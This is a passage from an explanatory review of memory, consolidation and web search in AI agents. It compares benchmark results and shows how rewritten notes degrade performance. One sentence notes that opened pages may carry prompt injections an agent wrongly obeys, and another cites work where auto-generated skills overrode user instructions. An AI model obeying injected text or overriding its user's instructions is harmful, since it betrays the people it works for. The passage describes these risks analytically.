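| System | Model | Normalised gain (%) | Normalised reward (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
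| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | $31.5 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 | $7.6 |
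| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | $14.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 | $15.2 |

Every system gained on average, but the best captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gained 25.4% with full context and 18.2% with a notepad. With GPT-5.4, the notepad and ACE gained less than half as much as full context, and ACE cost more than any other system.

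Mem0 doesn't fit the general claim, because it gained as much as full context with the same model at nearly the same price, although its reward was lower (15.1% against 20.1%, with wide margins of error on both). Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on both measures with a notepad than with full context, again within the margins of error. A more careful conclusion is that full context is a strong baseline, and a memory system has to beat it to justify the added complexity.

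With GPT-5.4, the better method depended on the task. Mem0 had a higher normalised gain than full context on the database (36% against 24%) and the software bugs (27% against 7%), but full context was ahead on the radio spectrum (38% against 20%) and sales (57% against 42%). This may be because a few exact facts, such as a column name, are enough to answer a database question, whereas a forecast draws on the whole series of past results.

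Averages also hide cases where memory hurt performance. Across the 12 systems and six tasks, the gain was negative in 16 of the 72 combinations, though some of these losses are small enough to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had an average gain of 18.2%, but its results varied widely by task. It had the best gain of any system on sales, where it captured 75% of the available improvement, but in poker it won 317 big blinds without its notes and only 115 with them.

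A large gain can also come from a poor starting point. In the survival task, that same notepad system had the largest gain of all 12 and the lowest score. It scored −1.58 without memory and −0.78 with it, on a scale where zero is the score for giving every group of patients the study's overall average. In bug fixing, ACE had the highest score, 11.6 out of a possible 19, but its gain was only 1.6 because it already scored 10.0 without memory. The score is more useful for choosing a system to fix bugs, and the gain is more useful for deciding whether to pay for the playbook.

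That difference is less certain than the published margins of error suggest. The researchers ran each system's stateless baseline only once per task, and the margins appear to reflect only the variation among the stateful runs. On the software bugs, GPT-5.4 without memory scored between 8.1 and 10.0, depending on which memory system's set-up it used. Mem0 gained 2.3 points more than full context on that task, but more than half of this lead came from its lower baseline. Repeating the stateless run would be much less trouble for a builder than drawing the wrong conclusion.

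Asawa and colleagues also split each system's gain into its gain on the first instance after a change and its gain later, once it had received feedback on the new situation. ACE and full context with GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing right after a change, so their experience helped mainly while conditions stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most from one situation to the next but adapted less well to new information. This split is based on few observations, since the database, for example, changes only once in a run.

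The advantage of full context may not last over longer use. The tasks have between 12 and 120 instances, and Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments can run longer. After several years of monthly runs, the timetable agent's full history would no longer fit in its context.

### Separating memory from a second chance

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to ordinary office work. More than 50 specialists wrote its 120 tasks, which have five levels each and cover 89 professional roles. In one task, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a processor design, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks them for security and finally writes a notice for customers. Later levels depend on findings from earlier ones. An agent passes a level only if its work meets every item on a checklist, and if it fails, the remaining levels of that task count as failed too.

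The CLE Team ran every combination through all 120 tasks in one fixed order and let the harness keep its memories and skills from task to task. In the first trial, the agent could submit its work once per level. In the second, if a submission failed, the agent was told what kind of requirement it had missed and could revise and resubmit once.

| System | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, with feedback and a resubmission | Tasks completed, second trial |
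|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Hermes-Agent with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

Of the 17 combinations, 16 passed more levels in the second trial, with a median rise of 5.3 percentage points. The best system still failed more than half of the levels. For Claude Code with Opus 5, allowing a second trial raised the total cost from $411 to $721 and the running time from 33 to 59 hours, partly because the agent reached more levels.

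These figures don't measure how much memory contributed. Agents could carry knowledge from task to task in both trials, so the comparison shows the combined effect of feedback and another attempt. The two trials were also separate runs of the whole benchmark, so chance affected the difference. The CLE Team says that isolating the effect of memory would require a matched run in which the harness returns to its initial knowledge before each task, with everything else unchanged, but it reports no such run.

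Even that control would measure only what agents carry from one task to the next. Within a task, files and application records from earlier levels remain available, and later levels refer to such files in 88 of the 120 tasks. An agent may pass level three because its own level-one report is still in the folder. The benchmark also lets an agent start at a later level with the necessary files prepared, so researchers could test the effect of memory separately. If an agent that had worked through the first two levels did better at the third than an agent that received only equivalent files, the difference would come from what the first agent remembered.

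The results do show that the choice of agent framework matters. The CLE Team ran six models in each of two open frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent passed more levels with every model, averaging 28.2% in the second trial compared with 16.8% for OpenClaw. But the frameworks differ in more than their memory, and Hermes-Agent used nearly twice as many tokens, so it's not clear what caused the gap.

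Grading adds some uncertainty. The CLE Team uses an AI agent as the grader, and it agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual checklist items. But a level has 27 items on average, and wrongly failing one item fails the whole level and blocks access to later levels. If disagreements were independent, more than half of 27-item checklists would contain at least one. Many of these disagreements wouldn't change the level's grade, because the work would have failed on another item anyway, but it's hard to tell from the published agreement rate how often whole levels get the wrong grade.

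### Tracing a gain back to the notes

A builder can't tell from a low gain what to repair. In one run of the survival task in Continual Learning Bench, the agent needed variables that the current study lacked but earlier studies had covered. It decided that they didn't apply and entered the same survival figures for 28 of 36 groups of patients. The agent already had the relevant material in its notepad, so recording more would not have helped.

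*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both an agent's later scores and how it reached them. The benchmark has 26 scenarios with 204 sessions in total. The context is cleared after every session, so an agent can carry something over only through stored notes, skills, files or session histories. In most scenarios, an early session supplies something that a later session requires but does not repeat. The researchers run the later session with and without access to the stored material, keeping the prompt, tools, grader and random seed the same.

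The scenarios test four uses of memory: recalling a fact or preference, repeating a technical procedure with several steps, consulting a stored reference at the right moment, and replacing an old rule with a new one. The table shows the gain for four of the seven models tested, on a scale from 0 to 1. All four ran in the Hermes framework, and the figures are averages of three runs.

| What the agent needs | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiniMax-M2.7 |
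|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact or preference | +0.23 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.26 |
| A procedure | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| A stored reference | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| A replacement for an old rule | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Average | +0.20 | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.13 |

Stored experience helped these models much more with facts and corrections than with procedures. All four scored 0.60 or less on procedures without stored material, so they had room to improve. They may have failed to save a usable procedure, failed to retrieve it, or made mistakes in carrying it out. This is a reason to test whether the timetable agent can use a note such as "the office wants one file per operator" separately from whether it can follow a stored ten-step routine for a difficult website.

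Xue and colleagues add further controls for gains that don't come from learning. In some sessions they remove the earlier information, and in others they supply similar but irrelevant material, outdated memories or the wrong skill. They accept a gain as evidence of learning only if it exceeds what these controls could explain.

They also check the record of each run for signs that the agent saved the right material, read it later and updated it when necessary, and they convert these signs into a score between 0 and 1. Hermes and another framework, nanobot, both gained 0.13, but Hermes scored 0.64 on this measure and nanobot 0.57. Part of nanobot's gain may therefore not have come from saving and reusing material, though a gap of 0.07 is modest.

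The researchers used such records to design Hermes+, a version of Hermes with five changes to how it plans, retrieves and saves. The average gain rose from 0.13 to 0.15, an increase smaller than the variation between runs, while the evidence score rose from 0.64 to 0.73. The improvement was clearest when the agent had to replace old information, where the five changes together produced a gain of 0.24, compared with 0.16 for the change to how a session ends alone and 0.06 for the change to retrieval alone. The changes probably made the agent use its memory more as intended, but the overall scores don't yet prove that users would get better results.

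### Why the tests give different pictures

Evo-Memory shows how much a test's results depend on its tasks and control. In that paper, Wei and colleagues arranged ten existing datasets into sequences and told the agent after each task whether it had succeeded. Asawa and colleagues object to this design because the problems in ordinary benchmarks are independent, so a capable model can solve them without learning from earlier ones.

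The results partly support this objection. On mathematics problems, exam questions and other tasks that need only one answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.54 without memory and 0.59 with the best memory method. The benefits were larger in simulated environments where the agent takes many steps and similar situations recur. Wei and colleagues also found that their own method, ReMem, which lets the agent revise its notes while it works, helped more on datasets whose tasks were more alike. The correlation between task similarity and improvement was 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though these figures come from only a handful of datasets.

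The following figures are average success rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in four simulated environments.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 24% |
| ReAct, without persistent memory | 57% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 49% |
| Mem0 | 50% |
| ExpRAG | 63% |
| ReMem | 78% |

Every memory method at least doubled the plain baseline's success rate, but ReAct solved more tasks than Agent Workflow Memory and Mem0. ReAct is the fairer comparison for ReMem because both reason between actions. ReMem's lead is 54 points over the plain baseline but 21 over ReAct. That is still a large difference, but ReMem's inventors measured it, and they used models that newer ones have since replaced.

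ExpRAG, also from Wei and colleagues, did well although it stores little more than each task, the agent's answer and the outcome. Continual Learning Bench likewise reports that keeping experience close to its original form often helps. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, found that distilled lessons worked better than raw trajectories on WebArena. When Wei and colleagues included failed attempts in the memory, ExpRAG's success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash on household and science tasks dropped from 56% to 38%, while the rates for most of the other methods barely changed.

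Continual Learning Bench, PAST-Bench and Evo-Memory all found evidence that stored experience can help, but the benefit varied greatly with the task. *Continual Learning Exam* has no run without memory, so it can't show whether stored experience helps. All four tests found that the same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. In Continual Learning Bench, GPT-5.4's gain ranged from 7.8% to 20.2% depending on the harness. A result for a model therefore doesn't carry over to an agent that someone else has built around it.

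Gains are larger in PAST-Bench than in Continual Learning Bench, mainly because the tests require different kinds of learning. Converted to normalised gain, the averages for the four models in PAST-Bench are roughly 28% to 40%, compared with 6% to 25% in Continual Learning Bench. In PAST-Bench, the agent usually receives the useful rule or procedure in an early session and has to keep it, whereas in Continual Learning Bench it first has to work out the pattern from scattered observations.

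The same distinction helps explain why agents in PAST-Bench often gained a lot from corrections, while those in Continual Learning Bench tended to keep relying on outdated information. PAST-Bench gives agents the new rule explicitly and with authority, but the database in Continual Learning Bench changes without notice. The timetable agent will face both situations. The travel office might explicitly tell it to save spreadsheets instead of PDFs, but when Hillside Buses redesigns its website, the agent has to notice for itself that its note no longer applies.

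## Finding notes that make the agent worse, and correcting them

Memory sometimes lowered an agent's score in Continual Learning Bench. Some notes become harmful because the world has changed since the agent wrote them. Others become harmful because a model keeps rewriting them, even when the world hasn't changed. This rewriting is one form of consolidation, in which a model turns trajectories or older notes into lessons.

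Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether consolidation spoils notes even when the experience behind them is good. (They are a different group from the inventors of ACE.) Much of their work uses puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The researchers generated the puzzles from six rules for selecting objects, such as "the largest object" or "objects inside a frame", and seven operations, such as recolouring or hollowing out. They therefore knew which puzzles belonged together and could check whether the notes matched those groups.

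### Three faults in consolidated lessons

A model may group unlike cases together. In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles ten times, updating its notes after each puzzle with a correct program in view. Only one note remained after the 190 updates, although the puzzles covered all six selection rules. It described how to treat the largest object as a frame, delete the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. The researchers then gave the model a new puzzle that only required deleting every object of one colour. With the note, GPT-5.4 looked for a frame, produced an empty grid and failed all ten tests. Without notes, it wrote a short program that passed all ten.

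Agents can copy stored experience very closely. In another run, the notes covered only puzzles about the most common shape. Given a puzzle about the largest object, GPT-5.4 wrote nearly the same program it had written without notes, but this one selected objects by shape instead of size, which cut the score from ten out of ten tests to two.

Lessons also lose the conditions where they apply. GPT-5-mini rewrote its notes 50 times after seeing one puzzle about recolouring the largest object. Size appeared in the first version, but by the last it had become "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which doesn't tell the reader what to measure. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, 21 of 38 notes ended up starting with advice to always light objects with the desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp.

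Vote counts can hide this loss. ExpeL's top rule on ALFWorld began as concrete advice for examining one object with another. After 200 rounds of edits, it had 99 votes but had become a general recommendation to favour actions that advance the current subgoal. A rule keeps its votes even when an edit changes its meaning, so most of the 99 were for earlier versions. A builder who used vote counts to choose which notes to trust would have kept this one.

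The remaining fault arises when an agent's tasks are too similar. When Zhang and colleagues kept giving the model puzzles with the same selection rule, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Some of ACE's notes on ALFWorld were similarly narrow, including one that applied only if the task involved a mug, a fridge and a cabinet that was already open. A timetable agent that had worked only from June to August might record that the file labelled "summer" is the current one.

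### How repeated rewriting adds to the damage

A model rewrites its notes from the previous version, so it can't restore a condition that version dropped unless the original record is still available. If each rewrite independently has a 98% chance of preserving a given detail, the chance that the detail remains after 50 rewrites is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Real losses aren't independent, and a mistake in one version can also affect what the model writes next.

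Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at 100% without memory. The model updated its notes after each puzzle and had correct solutions at every step. By the tenth round it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it instead drew its notes from the whole set in a single pass, it still solved 18 or 19 of the 19. Ten repetitions gave a smaller contrast, 70.0% for notes written in one pass and 55.8% for notes updated puzzle by puzzle. (The paper's abstract reports that the model "fails on 54%" of the puzzles, but the results in the body show that about 54% was its success rate.)

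A wider test used 33 puzzles and ten runs:

| GPT-5.4 on 33 puzzles | Average solved per run | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round of consolidation | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The comparison with no memory makes the notes look worse than they are, because the researchers selected puzzles that the model had solved without memory, and some of those successes were probably lucky. If the 33 puzzles include the original 19, and the model could solve those reliably and the others at least half the time, it should have averaged at least 79% without memory, but it averaged 58.5%. The fall from 55.1% to 38.5% is better evidence, because both figures come from runs with notes.

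To find out which part of the process causes the damage, the researchers had GPT-5.4 learn from 400 puzzles, one at a time, and then tested it on 50 new ones. They varied what the model could see and change during each update.

| How the model updates its notes | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| It may rewrite old notes | 43.2% |
| It may only add notes, and sees the old ones | 50.0% |
| It may add or delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
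| It may only add notes, and doesn't see the old ones | 70.0% |
| It keeps the solved puzzles and their programs instead | 76.6% |
| No memory | 38.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting notes in place is the most damaging step, but the table doesn't establish this. Banning only rewriting raised the score by 6.8 points, no more than the typical variation between runs. Hiding the old notes as well added another 20 points, but it didn't consistently help when the model processed eight puzzles at a time. The middle three results also appear to come from single runs. The broader pattern is clearer, since every restriction on rewriting raised the score and the solved puzzles themselves scored highest. Part of their lead may come from their format, because worked solutions described in words scored 70.4%, about the same as the best set of notes.

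Long prompts don't explain the decline. The researchers padded prompts with unsolved puzzles until they grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, and accuracy fell by only 2.2 points with GPT-5.5 and 3.6 with GPT-5.4.

The skill of the model that maintains the notes probably matters. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 wrote ten notes. With them, Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, completed 41 of 48 tasks, up from 19 without notes. After GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, rewrote the notes 200 times, Qwen completed only 22. In another run, GPT-5-nano merged 50 notes into one in a single update, and the number of completed tasks fell from 37 to 24. A builder who uses a small model to maintain the notes to save money could lose most of what a stronger model has learned.

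Strong models also had trouble maintaining their own notes. Zhang and colleagues ran four of them in OpenCode, a programming agent, and let each inspect, revise and delete its notes freely. The figures below are percentages of 50 test puzzles, so one puzzle equals two percentage points.

| Model | No memory | Peak | Step 400 | Step 400 compared with no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 | −10 |
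| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 | +8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 | −10 |

All four models declined from their peak, but the peak is the best of several measurements, so it is partly luck. The last column is more reliable. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up solving fewer puzzles than they did without notes, while Sonnet 5 still solved four more. Zhang and colleagues' statement that every model fell to its no-memory level or below is therefore wrong for Sonnet 5.

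### How an error returns after someone deletes the note

Suppose the overly broad lesson about PDFs from July leads the timetable agent to save an incomplete web table in August and grade the run a success. In September a clerk notices the bad lesson and deletes it, but the August trajectory stays in the store with its passing grade. When a model is next used to find patterns in successful runs, it may produce a new lesson that web tables are the best source, which would bring back the error the clerk deleted.

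Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. (They did not devise Agent Workflow Memory, which is the work of another Wang and colleagues.) The path runs from lesson to trajectory to new lesson:

s → e → H → s′

Here s is the old lesson, e is a trajectory produced with s in the context, H is the set of records that a model later reads, and s′ is the lesson the model draws from those records. Deleting s does not change e.

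There is suggestive evidence that lessons inherit errors from earlier lessons in practice. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where they had retrieved it. Lessons descended from a flagged lesson were flagged more often in most of six settings, by up to 55 points. But agents may retrieve certain lessons mainly on hard tasks, which would produce the same pattern without any inherited error. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't checked these totals against the underlying logs.

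Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.4 read its failed attempts at their puzzles as well as its successes, hoping that it would remove bad notes. Instead, it mistook a recurring fragment of faulty code for a deliberate rule, and two of its five final notes described an operation that none of the puzzles used.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories but never stores lessons. When a new task arrives, it proceeds as follows:

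1. The harness finds up to ten similar past tasks in a log of outcomes. The log records how the agent used its experience each time, in one of four modes. It can read old trajectories as they are ("none"), extract action patterns from successes ("imitation"), draw up a plan from successes ("strategic"), or derive warnings from failures ("corrective").
2. It scores each past attempt as r = y − λκ, where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, κ is the number of extra model calls spent on writing guidance, and λ is 0.05. A success with one extra call therefore earns 0.95.
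3. For each mode, it averages these scores, giving more weight to similar and recent tasks. It adds a bonus of c√(log N / n), where N is the number of past tasks found, n the number that used this mode, and c is 0.5. The bonus favours modes that the agent has seldom tried. The harness picks the mode with the highest total.
4. It retrieves up to five suitable trajectories. Unless the mode is "none", a model turns them into guidance for this task alone.
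5. The agent attempts the task with that material in its context.
6. The harness stores the trajectory and the outcome, and throws the guidance away.

The harness also forces the agent to try every mode early on, and later picks a mode at random 10% of the time. Otherwise, bad luck at the start could permanently rule out a useful mode.

In the main test, each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and tested it on separate tasks. The table shows average success rates in percent over three runs with different random seeds.

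| Model and benchmark | ReAct, no memory | Reflexion | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
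| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence had the highest score in seven of the nine settings. With Gemma, Reflexion was slightly ahead on ALFWorld, and the agent that stored both trajectories and lessons was ahead on ScienceWorld, but both leads were within the variation between seeds. Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9% across all nine settings, compared with 53.5% for stored trajectories and 49.0% for stored lessons.

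Despite the paper's title, agents with stored lessons beat ReAct in every setting. Memory hurt performance in a few cases with the weakest model. Llama-4-Scout solved 7.2% of ALFWorld tasks with ExpeL's rules and 29.3% with no memory.

The most direct test varied only whether the agent kept guidance for later tasks or discarded it after use. Llama-4-Scout scored 26.7% on ALFWorld when it kept the guidance and 54.7% when it discarded it. Keeping guidance lowered Qwen3-Coder-Next's score on the same benchmark by only 3.3 points. On WebShop, it lowered the two models' scores by 12.3 and 6.7 points. These results support discarding guidance, but they don't prove that error reproduction caused the losses, since a bad lesson also does harm each time the agent reads it.

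Wang and colleagues measured that direct harm separately. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for AppWorld, one correct and one with a wrong rule, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks with each kind. It completed 40% with the correct skills, 23% with no skills and 20% with the wrong ones. Compared with having no skills, it completed about five more tasks with the correct skills and about one fewer with the wrong ones. Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues (2026), in *Holding a Steady Course*, cite earlier work in which automatically generated skills caused other problems, introducing programming faults or overriding the user's instructions.

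### Tracing a failure to its note

A builder who suspects that the notes are making the agent worse needs a fixed set of test tasks, saved copies of the notes from different dates, and a log of which notes the harness loaded in each run. The builder then checks the whole file first and narrows the search to a single entry.

1. **Compare three conditions.** Run the same tasks with no notes, with the current notes, and with the trajectories from which the model drew them. Keep everything else the same, and don't let the agent update its memory during the test.
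2. **Retest old successes.** After each consolidation, rerun some tasks that the agent used to complete. If one starts to fail, run it with older copies of the notes until you find the update that broke it.
3. **Find the first bad action.** Compare the failed run with a successful one and look for the point where they part. Then search the loaded notes for advice that recommends the bad action.
4. **Remove only that note and repeat the task several times.** If the failures stop, restore the note to see whether they return, then check that its removal doesn't break other tasks.
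5. **Look for descendants.** List the trajectories that the agent produced with the note in its context, and the lessons that a model later drew from them. Correct any wrong verdicts on those trajectories before the agent learns from them again.

The comparison in step 1 can have several outcomes:

| Result | What to examine |
|---|---|
| Notes score below no notes | Stop loading the notes while you look for the harmful ones |
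| Notes beat no notes, but trajectories do better | The lessons have lost something that the records still contain |
| Notes and trajectories both score below no notes | Retrieval may be choosing unsuitable records, or the records may carry wrong verdicts |
| Notes beat both | Keep the notes, and continue to retest old successes |

Comparing notes with trajectories can show that an agent does much worse with the notes. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of ALFWorld tasks without memory, 75% with ACE's notes and 91% with the collected records of past attempts, averaged over four repeats. Those records were summaries of single attempts, so the test shows the harm from merging attempts more than the harm from shortening them. Notes can also do better than records, as they did with ReasoningBank. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of AppWorld tasks with ACE's notes and at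 most 70% with any set of records. Because results vary, builders have to run the comparison on their own agent and tasks.

Chance can easily hide a bad note or make a good one look bad. If the timetable agent has a 50% chance of getting each of 20 operators' timetables right, the standard deviation of its score between runs is about 11 percentage points. A drop from 11 correct timetables to 9 in one run is therefore no reason to delete a note.

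Zhang and colleagues ran the removal test on WebShop, with eight workflows that a model had drawn from 128 perfect shopping runs. One workflow was to move to the next page of search results when the first page held no match. Agents that read it tended to keep turning pages and never buy anything. When the researchers removed only this workflow, the success rate rose. Inspecting the training data alone would not have revealed the problem, because every run behind the workflow had succeeded.

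### Choosing a remedy

The safest change is to keep the original records, even if the agent normally reads only the lessons. A builder can use the records to rebuild a damaged lesson or check where it came from. Keeping them doesn't remove every error, because a recorded run can contain bad actions and a wrong verdict, as the Hillside run did before the clerk complained.

Consolidating less often also helps. In ten runs on the puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved 43.2% when it updated its notes after every example, 47.8% after every eight and 59.0% after every thirty-two. The model can sort examples more reliably when it sees many at once. Letting the model decide when to consolidate made no consistent difference. Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that this freedom gave double the accuracy of forced consolidation, but in the ten runs its accuracy was six points higher with single examples and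 eight and four points lower with groups of eight and thirty-two.

In KEEL, a system by Fan and colleagues, each skill in the agent's notes must include when it applies, how to check the result and what its limits are. Every claim within a skill must come with citations to the test results that support it. A claim becomes "confirmed" when the agent uses it in a later task and passes the relevant checks. If a check contradicts a claim, KEEL hides the claim from the agent but keeps the record. A corrected version gets a new identifier so that it can't inherit trust from the old one, which happened with ExpeL's top rule.

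On 166 tasks from the SkillFlow benchmark, KEEL raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate from 44.0% to 65.7%, compared with 53.6% for the benchmark's own method of writing skills. The cost per task rose from $0.19 to $0.80. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 6.0 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 8.4. Fan and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle to interpret the evidence or apply the extra material. KEEL also needs a verifier that reports the result of each check separately. The travel office could supply a simple one that tests whether a timetable has expired and whether it lists every stop.

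Deleting harmful notes has little downside. In the experiment on updates, the model did better when it could add and delete notes (64.0%) than when it could only add them (50.0%). The benefit of screening notes before storing them is less certain. When GPT-5.5 vetted new skills for WebShop, an agent that relied on stored lessons improved from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when Wang and colleagues gave the same vetted skills to Anti-Persistence, its score fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, so notes that pass screening can still distract an agent that already has better material.

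The store of records keeps growing. The timetable agent adds 240 a year if it keeps one for each operator and month. Storage is cheap, but text in the context costs money at every step, so the harness should load only a few records. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next had a success rate of 96.0% with five trajectories, compared with 86.0% with one and 91.3% with ten. Anti-Persistence needs extra calls to write its guidance, although shorter attempts can make up for them. It averaged about 9.3 model calls per task, compared with about 9.5 for stored trajectories, but it was the cheapest of the four memory designs in only one of the nine settings.

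Zhang and colleagues don't regard raw histories as a permanent answer, because an agent that retrieves only a few records can miss a pattern spread across many. Suppose most operators switch to winter timetables in the second week of December, and the evidence is spread over 20 records. An agent that loads five of them for one operator may never notice the pattern. A model that reads all the December records in one pass could write the lesson down, list the operators it covers and link to the records behind it. The next year, it should write the lesson again from the records instead of editing the old version.

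## Adding web search and measuring what it contributes

An agent's notes cover only what it or its office has already come across. When a timetable moves to a web address that nobody has recorded, the agent has to search for it. It is hard to measure how much the search helped, because the model may have been able to answer without it, and the test's answers may be on the web.

### The search loop

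Web search usually consists of two tools. One takes a query and returns a ranked list of addresses with short excerpts, and the other opens a page and returns its text or a summary. The model decides everything else. Suppose the Lakeside Coaches website disappears in October and the timetable agent needs the winter timetable.

1. The agent forms a query from what it lacks, such as "Lakeside Coaches winter timetable 2026".
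2. It chooses a page. The results don't include the operator's own site, so it opens a recent newspaper article instead of an old forum post.
3. It extracts what matters for the task. According to the article, Valley Travel took over Lakeside's routes in September.
4. It checks this against another source, the transport authority's list of operators. A second newspaper that had copied the article would not count as confirmation.
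5. It revises the query and searches for Valley Travel's timetables.
6. It stops when it has a timetable with the right routes and dates. If its budget runs out first, it reports the gap.

Any page it opens may also contain a prompt injection, text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

Agents often revise their queries badly. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents, traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a page it had found. After a failed search, agents often only reworded the query. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. Such an agent might try "Lakeside bus times" and "Lakeside Coaches schedule" and never follow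 up the takeover.

### BrowseComp

The best-known test of this skill is BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The question writers worked backwards from a fact. For example, a writer might pick a small bus company, then ask which bus company was founded by a former goalkeeper, once ran a ferry and moved its depot in a certain year. Each clue fits many companies, but anyone who has the name can confirm all three quickly.

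At the launch, browsing raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.6% to 1.9%, while Deep Research, an OpenAI system trained to browse, answered 51.5% of the questions. The gap between the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of training, because Deep Research also used a stronger reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length but had no browser, scored 9.9%. GPT-4o also scored low partly because the question writers had discarded questions it could answer.

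Scores have since risen above 90%. In October 2026, Steel's leaderboard, which mostly lists developers' self-reported results, had GPT-5.6 Sol in first place with 92.2%, using four agents in parallel. GPT-6 Astra followed with 91.5%, Kimi K3 with 91.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 90.8%. A table in R&D World (2026) lists 93.3% for Claude Mythos 5 with several agents and 88.0% for the same model working alone. With 1,266 questions, a score near 91% can vary by about 1.6 points in either direction by chance alone, so the leaders' scores are too close to rank them reliably.

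The set-up makes a larger difference to scores. *LiveBrowseComp* ran 11 models in one harness with at most 250 steps and 256,000 tokens of context, and did not compact the context when it filled up. Many developers do compact it in their own runs, and some of those runs continue for up to 10 million tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 72.1% in the shared harness and 82.7% in OpenAI's report. The corresponding scores were 67.0% and 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 61.4% and 83.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

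### What training for search changes

Developers can add a search tool without changing the model's weights, or they can update the weights by training the model to search. This training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good search trajectories, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts.

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same question several times. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

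Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

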